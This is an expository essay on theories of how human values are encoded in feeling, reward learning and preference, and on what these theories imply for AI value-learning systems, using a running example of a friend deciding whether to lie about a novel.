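# How human values are encoded in evaluation and choice: theories, evidence and use in AI

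## What it means for a value to be encoded

A mind encodes a value when one of its states, such as a feeling, a stored estimate or a belief about consequences, carries that value and affects what the person judges or does. People judge acts right or wrong and choose some options over others, usually quickly. To do this, something in the mind must mark the options as better or worse. Psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what that something is.

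A simple example introduces the vocabulary. Ruth has read the novel her friend Daniel spent four years writing, and she thinks it is dull. When he asks what she thought, she can tell him the truth or say she loved it.

### Six things in one choice

Suppose Ruth tells Daniel that she doesn't like his book, and his face falls. In reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from good and bad outcomes, that moment counts as a negative reward for Ruth. Reward is the immediate signal, good or bad, that a learner receives from an event. A value function is the learner's estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. An action can bring a positive immediate reward and still have a low value. If Ruth lies, Daniel beams, and her immediate reward is positive. But suppose he then sends the book to thirty agents, gets thirty refusals and works out that she never liked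 it. A learner that took such later outcomes into account would have given the lie a low value from the start.

A preference is a disposition to choose or rank one option above another, whatever the reason. Ruth may prefer to lie out of kindness, out of cowardice, or because she is in a hurry.

Affect is how a person's state feels to her as she decides. Psychologists commonly describe it by valence, which is how good or bad it feels, and arousal, which is how activated or calm she is. (Valence can also mean how good or bad a representation is, whether or not anyone feels anything.) *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* places both anger and sadness at high displeasure, but anger at high arousal and sadness at low arousal. An emotion is a patterned response to how a person has appraised a situation, and it is about something. Ruth feels guilty about the lie, for example,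 whereas a low mood need not be about anything. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, shows how much the appraisal matters with the example of sadness, which events with no physical feature in common can all produce, provided the person takes each of them as the loss of something precious.

Finally, Ruth thinks people ought to be honest. This is a moral value, a standard of right and wrong that she applies to everyone, including Daniel. Her dislike of slow novels may be just as strong, but she doesn't think people who enjoy them do wrong. According to *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021), people experience their moral convictions, unlike their other strong attitudes, as universally and objectively true, and hold to them comparatively firmly against pressure from authorities and peers.

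These things usually vary together, but not always. Chicago Booth's *People can handle the truth (more than you think)* reports that most people hold honesty as a moral principle but frequently avoid it in daily life, so a moral value is a poor predictor of what a person will prefer on a given occasion. Affect and reward can differ too. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *Prosocial emotions predict individual differences in economic decision-making during ultimatum game* compared two kinds of surprise as predictors of refusal: getting less money than expected and feeling less pleased than expected. Both mattered, but the surprise in feeling had the larger weight (0.91 against 0.60 in the fitted model), so a theory based only on money would leave out much of what influenced these players.

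### How a learner builds an estimate

The simplest account of how a value estimate forms is one line long:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the current estimate, r is the reward just received, and the arrow means "replace the old V with this". The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner received and what it expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error is added to V. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, trace the rule to a model that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed for conditioning in animals.

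Suppose Ruth has no expectations about telling friends hurtful truths, so V starts at 0, and her learning rate α is 0.2. She tells one friend the truth and it goes badly (r = −1). The prediction error is −1 − 0 = −1, and the new estimate is 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. She tries again with the same result. She partly expected it this time, so the error is smaller, −1 − (−0.2) = −0.8, and the estimate moves to −0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.36. A third bad outcome would take it to −0.488. The steps shrink as the estimate approaches −1, where the error would be zero and the estimate would stop changing. With α = 0.9, the first bad outcome would have taken the estimate straight to −0.9, but Ruth would also forget earlier outcomes quickly. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge show that at this rate only the last two outcomes have any real influence on the next choice.

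In this rule, r does not have to be food or money. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge describe social prediction errors, such as the difference between a person's expectation that their action would help somebody and what they learn about whether it did.

The rule also allows a mistaken estimate to persist if it discourages Ruth from trying again. Suppose that after the two bad evenings she tries a third time and the friend thanks her, so that r = +1. The error is 1.36 and the estimate rises to −0.088, which is nearly neutral. But at −0.36 she may well decide not to try, and without a new outcome the estimate stays the same. Emma Levine and Taya Cohen may have found something like this in 2018. In their experiments, summarised in the University of Chicago's *People can afford to be more honest than they think*, participants expected honesty to be less pleasant than it turned out to be. One experiment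 had people give honest negative feedback to someone close to them. Avoidance would preserve such a mistake, although the result does not establish that avoidance caused it.

So far the estimate attaches only to the act that led to the punishment. To pass it back to earlier situations the learner needs a slightly longer rule, from a method called temporal-difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

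The situation s′ is the one that follows s, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The learner now corrects each estimate towards the reward it has just received plus its discounted estimate of what comes next. For simplicity, take γ = 1. Ruth sits down in the café where these conversations happen. Nothing bad has happened yet, so r = 0, but the estimate for what comes next is −0.36. The café's own estimate therefore moves from 0 to 0.2 × (−0.36) = −0.072. The next time a message arrives suggesting that café, the message's estimate changes by 0.2 × (−0.072), or about −0.014. Both estimates become more negative with repetition. The one-line rule cannot do this, as *SSCC TD* explains, because it compares predictions only with actual outcomes and never with later predictions. Animals can, since a click that comes before a light acquires some of the light's significance if the light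 already signals food.

Sotala sees the same spread in human fear. A person assaulted on a particular street may come to feel afraid at the thought of walking there, and a person who turns down trips to the zoo because of the snakes may in time grow anxious whenever somebody might suggest going. This resemblance doesn't establish that people store a value estimate for zoos, because someone who simply reasons that zoos have snakes would avoid them too.

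### Preferences and the numbers attached to them

Economists and decision theorists attach numbers to choices in a different way, and readers can easily mistake these numbers for the estimates above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which a person ranks X above Y. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that u(X) is greater than u(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y. If Ruth would rather tell Daniel a gentle truth than change the subject, and would rather change the subject than lie, then 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences. The numbers 900, 2 and −7 represent them equally well, because only the order has meaning.

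Theorists use gambles to measure how much more Ruth prefers one option to another. They assign 1 to the gentle truth and 0 to the lie. If she is indifferent between changing the subject for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the gentle truth and a 30 per cent chance of the lie, then changing the subject gets 0.7. Differences between the numbers are now meaningful, though the zero point and the size of the unit remain arbitrary. This method assumes that she can rank every pair of options and that her rankings never run in a circle. Real people do not always meet these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the death of two particular acquaintances or of one particular friend.

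Economists once largely took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, and a person preferred X to Y because X yielded more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected at the start of the twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately. After that, economists started from a person's ranking of the options and used utility numbers only to represent it. So a modern utility function involves no claim about what is in a person's head. Arbital's *Utility function* points out that the same choices fit more than one utility function, and that the agent may not represent any of them.

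A utility function omits much of how minds encode values, though economists can treat this as a strength. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. A utility function can represent that she values being vaccinated and that she values not having flu, but not that she values the vaccine *because* she does not want flu. Sotala adds that it also omits inner conflict. In one test, children can point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway. Read as a revealed preference, this means they prefer fewer treats, which is surely wrong. Wanting and liking also have separate neural processes, so an intervention can suppress one and leave the other intact, but a record of choices alone does not distinguish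 them.

### Which values, what carries them, and whether they are justified

Theories of encoding explain what in the mind carries a person's values. People tend to confuse this question with two others, which are what values the person has and whether those values are justified or anyone else should act on them.

In an example from De Font-Reaulx, a man values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. It is a psychological fact that he values smoking. The value might be carried by a pleasant feeling at the thought of a cigarette, or by an inference that depends on the false belief. Whether a helper should fetch him cigarettes is an ethical question that a brain scan cannot settle. The psychological and ethical questions are still connected, because a helper who knew that the value depended on a false belief would have a reason to correct the belief first.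 Skitka and colleagues report that people experience their moral convictions as objectively true, but that experience does not make any conviction true.

### Why AI researchers ask

A system built for value learning, which means finding out what people value and acting on it, needs a specific idea of what a value is, and much of the field has been vague about this. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximization. The sample grew out of four well-known papers, most of them about training models on human preferences, so it is tilted towards that approach. Pairs of annotators also agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on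 whether a paper defined value. Even so, the percentages are too high for the sampling alone to explain them.

The vagueness causes practical problems. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. De Font-Reaulx points out that a system using this technique might observe Miriam getting her injection and infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. It would then have no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu, and the reward function it had inferred would give it some reason to offer her a second, useless injection.

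There are four main accounts of how values are encoded, and what an AI system should look for depends on which is right. In the first, values are concepts that carry feelings, so the thought of deceiving a friend is already unpleasant when it comes to mind. In the second, several learning systems rate the same action separately, some from how similar actions turned out before (model-free evaluation) and some by working out its likely consequences now (model-based evaluation). In the third, most values are means to other values. For example, honesty might matter to Ruth because it protects trust. In the fourth, people construct many of their preferences when asked, so there may be no complete ranking to discover beforehand.

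### What each kind of evidence can show

Research on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, illustrates what different kinds of evidence can establish. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that most of the dopamine neurons recorded in monkeys fired more at an unexpected reward, did not change their firing at a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. The prediction error in the rules above follows the same pattern. But a recording shows only that activity correlates with a quantity. The activity might be a by-product, or it might track something else that varies with that quantity. Brain imaging in people has the same weakness. Researchers fit a learning rule to someone's choices, compute V and the prediction error for every trial, and look for regions whose signal follows them. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge caution that an apparent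 value signal may instead reflect how difficult, striking or arousing the choice was.

Intervening in a process can show whether it affects learning or choice. When a rat already expects food after one cue, it normally learns nothing about a second cue added to the first, because there is no prediction error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to stimulate rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, and the rats learned about the second cue. This showed that the stimulation could cause learning, which recordings alone could not have shown, but it did not establish what the dopamine signal represents. Later experiments found that dopamine contributes to learning even when no reward is involved, and Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the reward account substantially or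 to abandon it. Similarly, experiments that damp or provoke emotion in people making moral choices can show that emotion affects those choices, but not what the emotion represents.

Learning experiments can provide evidence about where values come from. An experimenter can control what follows each action and test whether people's choices change as a given learning rule predicts. To compare two rules, the experimenter can set up cases in which they predict different choices, because a choice that both rules predict is not evidence for one over the other.

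AI systems trained on human judgements offer another kind of evidence. If a system can learn from examples to predict people's moral judgements, then the examples contain enough information for the task and the system has found one way to use it, though people may use another. Researchers can also record and alter a trained system's internal activity far more freely than a brain's, which makes causal tests easier. However, what they find may reflect how the system was trained. Other researchers report that language models behave as if they maximized a utility function, but Smart and colleagues question whether this is surprising, given that developers train the models on the assumptions of rational choice theory.

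## Values as concepts that carry feeling

In Sotala's theory, a value is a concept that has come to feel good or bad to a person because they were rewarded or punished in situations it covers. For Ruth, valuing honesty largely means that the idea of deceiving Daniel feels bad and the idea of being honest with him feels good. Sotala wanted a definition that builders of value-learning systems could use, and arrived at this one after deciding that defining values as preferences was inadequate.

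### What preferences leave out

Sotala thinks utility functions have worse problems as a model of human values than the best-known one, which is that people choose inconsistently. Economists can model behaviour without knowing people's reasons, but a system that acts on a person's behalf often needs them.

A record of choices omits inner conflict and the difference between wanting and liking, as the previous section mentioned. Sotala's other example of conflict is a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. A record of choices also doesn't show how a person's preferences will develop, so a system that relied on it could not warn people about decisions they would later regret.

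Sotala's most concrete example of how values apply to new situations comes from American property law, which traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". After the aeroplane was invented, every transcontinental flight became a potential trespass against thousands of owners. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Sotala interprets the new rule as taking little from landowners while making a new kind of travel possible. Seeing this requires knowing why people wanted to control their land. A system that had recorded only the preference "ownership extends upwards indefinitely" would have no basis for revising it.

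A defender of utility functions could correctly reply that a complete ranking of outcomes would already include those involving aircraft. But nobody in the nineteenth century had such a ranking for a system to learn, and people had to work out what they thought about aircraft when aircraft arrived.

### From evolution to a feeling

Sotala's alternative begins with evolution. Natural selection favours organisms whose traits help them and their relatives to survive and reproduce, but no organism can observe its own lifetime fitness, so it cannot learn by trying to increase fitness directly. It has to learn from nearer signals, such as pain and hunger. Singh and colleagues made this idea precise in 2009 and 2010 by defining an optimal reward function:

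r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here r is a candidate reward function, and h is the whole history of an agent with that reward function in some environment. F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E averages over the environments the agent might be born into. The optimal reward function r* is the one that gives agents the highest average fitness. The agent never sees F and only tries to get more of the reward defined by r.

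This means that r* can reward behaviour that does nothing for fitness at the time. In one of their simulations, agents could act throughout their lives but could raise their fitness only in the second half. The best reward function rewarded young agents for learning simple behaviours that they would later need as parts of more complicated ones. Agents without it had to learn the whole sequence from scratch as adults. Sotala takes this as an explanation of why people enjoy play and curiosity for their own sake. The simulation shows only that such a reward function can be optimal. Selection should push real organisms towards r*, but it may not have got them there, and r* is the best reward function only on average across past environments.

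From these rewards, the brain learns a value function, as the previous section described. To do that in a world where no situation occurs twice, it has to treat some situations as the same. Sotala proposes that it uses concepts to do this. Suppose that a certain act in situation s₁ brings a reward, and that in each of s₂ to s₅ the organism can do something that leads to s₁. Then the organism should develop a common concept for s₂ to s₅, and that concept should be closer to its concept of s₁ than to its concept of a situation many actions away. Praising a dull novel, hiding a bill from a husband and inventing an illness to get out of a wedding look different, but each can end with someone finding out. That would be a reason for Ruth to have one concept, deceit, that covers all three.

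As evidence, Sotala cites the system that DeepMind trained in 2015 to play 49 Atari games. In its internal representation of *Space Invaders*, screens that looked different but had similar values lay close together, and screens that looked alike but differed in value lay far apart. This is weaker support than it seems, because DeepMind trained the network only to estimate the values of actions, and that training favored sorting screens by value. People also use concepts to predict, explain and talk, and a concept that is good for those purposes, such as "mammal", need not group situations by reward.

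People tend to find that their concepts feel pleasant or unpleasant, and Sotala suggests that this feeling at least partly encodes the value function. The rewards behind the function can be physical, like food and pain, but they also include the pleasantness or unpleasantness of emotions and the quick moral intuitions that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes. If this is right, a system designed to learn Ruth's values would have to find out which concepts she uses and how each one feels to her, and a list of her choices would be only indirect evidence of this.

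### Values that outlast their source

Sotala calls a value instrumental if it loses its appeal when the original reward stops, and intrinsic if it keeps that appeal. If Ruth cared about honesty only because her parents praised her for it, and stopped caring soon after she left home, honesty was an instrumental value for her. If she still cares about it at fifty, it has become intrinsic.

The simple learning rule has trouble producing lasting values. Suppose that Ruth's estimate for honesty is V = 0.8 and that from now on honesty brings her nothing, so r = 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, each unrewarded occasion multiplies the estimate by 0.8. After five occasions it is about 0.26, and after ten about 0.09. For an intrinsic value to survive, something has to stop this decline. Sotala describes concepts as becoming "imbued with reward", which suggests that the decline stops because being honest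 has itself become pleasant for Ruth, so r is no longer 0. But Sotala doesn't explain why this happens to some concepts and not to others. A value-learning system would need to know why, because it would have to predict which of a person's values will fade when circumstances change.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a feeling can outlast its source. In 1998 Sherman, Kim and Zajonc taught people the meanings of Chinese characters, half of them positive, such as "beauty", and half negative, such as "disease". Participants came to prefer the characters with positive meanings. The experimenters then told them that the characters' true meanings were neutral, such as "linen", but the preferences stayed the same. A mild liking for a character that lasts through one experiment is still very different from a commitment to honesty that lasts for decades.

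### Evidence that feelings guide choice

If affect encodes the value function, it should influence what people do. Psychologists call the tendency to judge options by the feelings they evoke the affect heuristic, and Sotala draws on two studies of it. Benthin and colleagues found in 1995 that high-school students' feelings about their mental images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. Peters and Slovic found in 1996, in a representative survey of American adults, that people's feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, even after allowing for their general worldview. Both results are correlations, and the influence could run the other way. For example, a student who already smokes has had many opportunities to form pleasant associations with smoking.

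A 1999 experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin provides more direct evidence of causation. They asked participants to memorise either two or seven digits, then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad on the way to another room. Of those memorising seven digits, 63 per cent chose the cake, compared with 41 per cent of those memorising two. The usual interpretation is that remembering more digits left less capacity for deliberation, so more people chose the immediately appealing option. This supports the idea that feelings can settle a choice quickly. It is less clear why people with attention to spare chose the fruit. The concept of health may also carry pleasant feelings but take longer to come to mind, which would fit Sotala's theory, or these people may have chosen by a process that does not depend on feeling. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

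Appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people appraise events, as in the earlier example of sadness, provides further support. Sotala adds that appraisals help a learner by identifying situations that are alike in some way that mattered in evolution. The responses are useful too. Sadness, for example, saves effort by making people passive when nothing can bring back what they have lost. In 2008 Marinier and Laird showed that emotions can serve as rewards, at least in a toy environment. They gave a learning agent simple appraisal-based emotions, and it learned faster than a standard agent. The emotional agent got frequent feedback on its progress, while the standard one got feedback only on reaching its goal.

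Rats normally dislike and avoid intensely salty tastes. When they become short of salt, they both like it and want it. Tindell and colleagues reported in 2009 that the wanting appears first, before the rats have tasted salt in their new condition. Sotala counts this in favour of the theory, since a value function ought to depend on the state of the body.

The result in rats counts against any theory on which a concept has one fixed feeling. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that feelings summarise past rewards. A learner could keep separate estimates for salt when it has enough and salt when it is deprived, but the rats should have had no estimate for the second case, because they had never experienced it. All their experience of intense salt had been bad. Some process must have worked out a new value from the state of the body before any new reward arrived.

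### Wanting without liking

The findings in rats also raise the question of whether a value is a form of liking or of wanting. Kent Berridge, the neuroscientist who drew the distinction in 1996, compares liking to a food's palatability and wanting to appetite or craving. Since one can occur without the other, a theory that identifies values with only one of them will get some cases wrong.

Sotala chose liking over wanting, and says the choice rests on an intuition. The values that matter most to people seem to be connected with things they enjoy, whereas wanting something without liking it sounds more like a compulsion. Liking also suits value learning, because few people would appreciate a machine that gave them things they crave but do not enjoy.

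But the choice treats two feelings as one, though they can differ. In the experiments on rats, liking is a reaction to a taste in the mouth. The affect in Sotala's theory belongs to a concept, and a person can feel it even when nothing is happening. Ruth may feel good about the idea of being an honest friend and still have a miserable evening being one. Honesty is not much of a value for her if liking means enjoying the event. It does qualify if liking means feeling good about the concept, but then we can't learn much about it from the research on liking and wanting.

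Addiction is the hardest case for the theory, as Sotala acknowledges. The theory can describe an addict's wish to quit as bad feeling around the concept of being a drug user, or good feeling around the concept of quitting, but it doesn't explain why the addict takes the drug anyway. Sotala suggests that a further theory could add separate mental modules, some pursuing short-term reward and others long-term reward, with the short-term modules overpowering the rest in addiction. Sotala also says the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, so the evidence above shows only that it is compatible with a range of findings, not that it has passed a test it could have failed.

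### A signal that rates thoughts

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, explains values mainly in terms of wanting. Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, uses "valence" for a brain signal that rates whatever thought a person is having. When the signal is positive, the thought stays and may lead to action. When it is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while things go well and otherwise turns in a random direction.

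Because valence rates thoughts, an activity has no valence of its own. Going to the gym can be appealing when thought of as "keeping my New Year's resolution" and unappealing when thought of as "going to that loud, cold, smelly place". In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* Byrnes proposes a simplified model in which a thought's valence is a weighted average of the valences of its parts, with weights that depend on attention. Suppose that for Ruth "being an honest friend" has a valence of 0.6 and "Daniel's face falling" has −0.8. If 70 per cent of her attention is on being honest, the thought of telling him the truth has a valence of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (−0.8) = 0.18, and she is inclined to do it. If 70 per cent is on his face, the valence is −0.38, and she starts thinking about something else to say.

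Some thoughts seem to be exceptions to the averaging model. For example, someone who hates an organisation may love the idea of fighting it, even though that thought contains the hated concept. Byrnes replies that "this organisation as the object of my anger" is a separate concept with a positive valence. That may be true, but the model is hard to refute if any exception can be treated as a new concept. Byrnes declines to give more detail, saying it would help people build artificial general intelligence.

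The model does offer an explanation of wanting without liking. In *[Valence series] Appendix A*, Byrnes treats pleasure and displeasure as a second signal, hedonic tone, which helps to determine valence:

valence = w × (hedonic tone) + (1 − w) × (learned guess)

The learned guess is the brain's estimate, from experience, of what valence the thought should have. The weight w is high when something is happening that innate circuits respond to strongly, such as water on a thirsty person's tongue, and low when someone is puzzling over a mathematics problem. Byrnes's example is a cold person who climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater. If the climb has a hedonic tone of −0.2, the guess for "I'm getting a sweater" is 0.6, and w is 0.3, then the valence is 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the person keeps climbing without enjoying it.

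The two signals also interact in learning. When w is high, the guess moves towards the hedonic tone, so ten pleasant seconds of massage make the idea of another massage attractive next week. When w is low, the guess for one thought moves towards the guess for the next thought, much as Ruth's bad experiences spread back to the café. Byrnes gave this part of the theory about a 30 per cent chance of being importantly wrong.

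Addiction seems less puzzling in Byrnes's theory than in Sotala's. A smoker who thinks about the taste and the relief has a thought with positive valence, and lights up. When the same smoker thinks about being a person with this habit, that thought has negative valence. The two thoughts occur at different times, and what the smoker does depends on which is present and how strong it is. Byrnes argues that people's statements about their values favour one side of such conflicts. When the smoker says "I'm going to quit", what matters is the valence of *saying* it, because people who are speaking naturally think about how their words will sound, and the cigarettes are some way off. So a system that asked people for their values would tend to get the ones they are pleased to have, including some with little influence on what they do.

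For the same reason, Byrnes thinks the definition of "values" is mostly a matter of wording, and he is content to use the word for whatever people sincerely say they value when asked. Sotala uses it more broadly, for any concept that has the right feeling, including one a person would be embarrassed to mention.

The weak point of Byrnes's theory is that no behaviour could count against it. Byrnes thinks it should seem almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone does something they dread, some aspect of it must have appealed to them, even if it was only getting it over with. Testing the theory would therefore require looking in the brain for a signal that keeps and discards thoughts in the way Byrnes describes.

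### A perception of good and bad

Neither theory so far explains what the feeling is about. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *On Valence* (2023) that valence represents the value of things, roughly as vision represents their size, and that this does not require the concepts of good and bad. He compares this to the sense of number that infants and many animals have. An animal that sees about thirty dots can tell them from forty, though not from thirty-five, without having the concept of thirty. Similarly, an animal could sense that one thing is better than another without being able to think "this is good".

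According to Carruthers, valence represents adaptive value. Evolution has fixed the value of some things, including food when hungry, tissue damage and, in humans, signs of admiration or contempt from the community. Other things acquire value by predicting these. Someone who wakes up vomiting after a chicken salad may be unable to bear the thought of chicken for weeks. When people choose, they imagine the alternatives, respond to each with some degree of valence, and generally take the one that ranks highest. Prediction errors in valence then correct their stored values.

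The main rival to Carruthers's theory is imperativism, which Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward defend. They hold that a pleasant experience contains the instruction "more of me!" and an unpleasant one "less of me!". Carruthers objects that these instructions are unnecessary, because scientists can already explain learning and choice in terms of represented value. Another objection is that people stare at gruesome accidents, when they should look away if their horror meant "less of this experience". On Carruthers's theory, they stare because very bad things are important to know about.

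This second objection is not decisive. Byrnes faces the same difficulty, because negative valence is supposed to get rid of a thought, yet people ruminate on their worries for hours. Byrnes replies that a separate mechanism, involuntary attention, holds such thoughts in place, and an imperativist could say the same about the accident.

The dispute affects what a value-learning system should aim at. Suppose Ruth hopes Daniel's novel will find a publisher. If her pleasure at the thought is a demand for more of that pleasure, a convincing false report of his success would give her what she wants. If the pleasure instead represents his success as good, the false report would give her nothing she cares about. Carruthers points out that the first view, a form of imperativism, implies that people make every decision to get certain experiences for themselves. The publisher's description of *Human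 Motives* (Carruthers, 2023) presents the representational view as leaving room for genuine altruism and for acting out of duty.

But the representational view also has an awkward consequence, because if valence represents *adaptive* value, it can be mistaken by a biological standard. A couple who use contraception and are delighted with their sex life would seem to be misperceiving its adaptive value, but they could reasonably reply that they have made no mistake about what they value. A system that used Carruthers's theory would therefore still have to choose between what the feeling represents and what the person cares about, which may differ.

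*Values, Valence, and Alignment* reverses Carruthers's explanation, arguing that it makes more sense to explain value by valence because valence is simple and value is complicated. On this view, many small control systems in the brain each produce a valence signal for the world as the person perceives it. An aggregation of those signals ranks possible worlds, and what people call their values is the experience of this aggregation. The post presents the idea as a sketch that depends on future neuroscience. The idea would remove the problem of the contented couple, since there would be no independent value for them to misperceive, but it would also make it harder to explain how anyone's feelings could be wrong.

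Carruthers has also changed position on whether good and bad belong to one scale. *Valence and Value* (Carruthers, 2018), as quoted in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, places pleasure and pain on "a single continuum of seeming value". By 2023, Carruthers treats positive and negative valence as two kinds of magnitude, which people can compare even though largely separate brain networks process them. If that is correct, someone can feel strongly both ways about the same thing at once, and a single number near zero would describe their state poorly.

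### How a moral belief could motivate

Some moral values do not seem to begin as feelings. Suppose Ruth has always thought white lies are harmless, then reads an argument that persuades her they are wrong. The thought of telling one has never felt bad to her. If choice depends on valence, it is unclear why her new belief would affect whether she tells them.

Carruthers answers by pointing to the effect of expectations on experience. People who expect a wine to taste good enjoy it more, people who expect a smell to be body odour find it worse, and people who expect pain feel it more intensely. In his 2018 paper, Carruthers argues that believing something is good can, in the same way, lead a person to experience it as good even if it caused no such feeling before. When Ruth next imagines telling Daniel that she loved his book, her belief that this would be wrong makes the imagined lie feel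 bad. The belief influences her decision only through this negative valence, which counts against lying.

This is plausible, but the evidence does not establish it. Wine, smells and pain all produce some experience that an expectation can alter. These studies did not test whether a conclusion reached by argument can produce a feeling where there was none. It would also help to know how large the effect is, because people often accept a moral argument without changing what they do. Carruthers's theory allows for this, since stronger feelings would outweigh a weak effect.

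Byrnes expects moral arguments to work only if they connect with something that already has valence. Nobody can persuade you that trousers should have an even number of belt loops by telling you that the number would otherwise be odd. "The oppressed will get justice" can move you because justice already appeals to you, and Byrnes traces that appeal through a long chain of learning to innate social drives such as compassion. Both theories predict that Ruth's new belief will affect her if the argument reminded her of friends she had hurt. An argument with no such associations could work under Carruthers's mechanism but not under Byrnes's, so an experiment could in principle compare the two.

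Carruthers's work suggests another way people might act against their values. Fear, desire and pain directly activate plans for movement, and these urges are separate from valence. *Pleasure and Desire* explains that people act on such an urge unless they inhibit it, and that it affects decisions only indirectly, because suppressing it can take effort and so be unpleasant. A smoker might reach for the packet before deciding to. Some lapses would then be failures of inhibition, and an AI system should not treat them as evidence of what the smoker values.

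### A mammalian starting point

All these theories trace values back to rewards or drives that evolution supplied. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose that human values consist of mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who with Lucy Biven identified seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Each has characteristic behaviour, and most have fairly specific brain regions. The panic system, for example, is active when a young animal loses contact with its mother.

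Sarma and Hay want to use this list as a starting assumption for an AI system that learns values by watching people. Their example is a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious but doesn't recognise that the family loves it. A system that began by assuming that mammals form attachments would need fewer observations to avoid this mistake, which matters if the robot is already cooking while it learns.

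They also hope that many conflicts of values will turn out to be shallower than they look. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, the first may really want spices and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit them both. Some disagreements are surely like this. But two people who share all seven of Panksepp's systems can still disagree about abortion, and it is not obvious what option would satisfy them both.

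The list is also least informative about the values this inquiry most needs to explain, such as honesty and fairness, which are not among the seven systems. Sarma and Hay's account implies that such values develop from the mammalian ones through cognition and culture, but Sarma and Hay say little about how. A later version, in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018), adds a level of specifically human elaborations, such as group membership, storytelling and gift-giving, but it also classifies values without providing a mechanism.

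A more basic worry is that the psychological findings may not replicate. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, note that replication projects have found very low success rates in several sciences, and call for a systematic effort to repeat the findings on which theories of human values depend. They cite Sotala's paper as part of the research area they mean. By 2018 they had opened a public project to collect suggestions for studies worth repeating.

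One of the disputes they want settled is about where emotions come from. Panksepp held that evolution built them into the mammalian brain. Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people largely construct them through social inference, and that much of the animal research rests on questionable interpretations. If Barrett is right, a robot that started with Panksepp's seven systems would have the wrong categories, and might need more observations to learn a family's values than a robot that started with no built-in categories.

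## Several evaluation systems that vote on moral choices

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) argues that a quick feeling usually produces a moral judgement, and that people come up with reasons afterwards, when somebody asks for them. This is close to Sotala's idea that values are concepts with feelings attached, applied to cases in which people believe they are reasoning. Later theorists agreed that most moral evaluation is automatic, but doubted that "feeling" and "reasoning" were the right names for its parts.

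### Judgement first, reasons afterwards

Haidt begins with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling together in France during a college vacation. One night they decide it would be interesting to have sex. She is already taking birth control pills, and he uses a condom as well. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. Haidt asks whether it was OK for them to do this.

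Most people say at once that what the siblings did was wrong, and then start looking for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember that the siblings used contraception. They say the siblings will be hurt, although in the story they were not. Many end up saying they know it is wrong but can't explain why. Haidt and two colleagues named this state moral dumbfounding in 2000, after interviewing 31 students. At first, 20 per cent of the students accepted what the siblings did. After an interviewer had argued against every reason they gave, still only 32 per cent did.

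In Haidt's social intuitionist model, a moral intuition is a judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad, without the person being aware of any steps leading to it. Someone who then has to justify the judgement argues like a lawyer building a case, while believing they are looking for the truth. The model is social because reasons mainly affect *other* people. If a friend argues with Ruth about white lies, the argument works by giving her a new intuition, and sometimes the friend's disapproval alone is enough to do this.

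Haidt does allow private thinking to change a judgement in two ways. A person can imagine being in someone else's place and so feel a new intuition that competes with the first. A person can also reason to a conclusion by logic alone, though Haidt expects this to be rare and to happen mostly when the first intuition is weak. A strong intuition can survive even when the person reasons to a different conclusion. Ruth, persuaded by an argument that white lies are wrong, might sincerely say so and still feel that telling one is fine.

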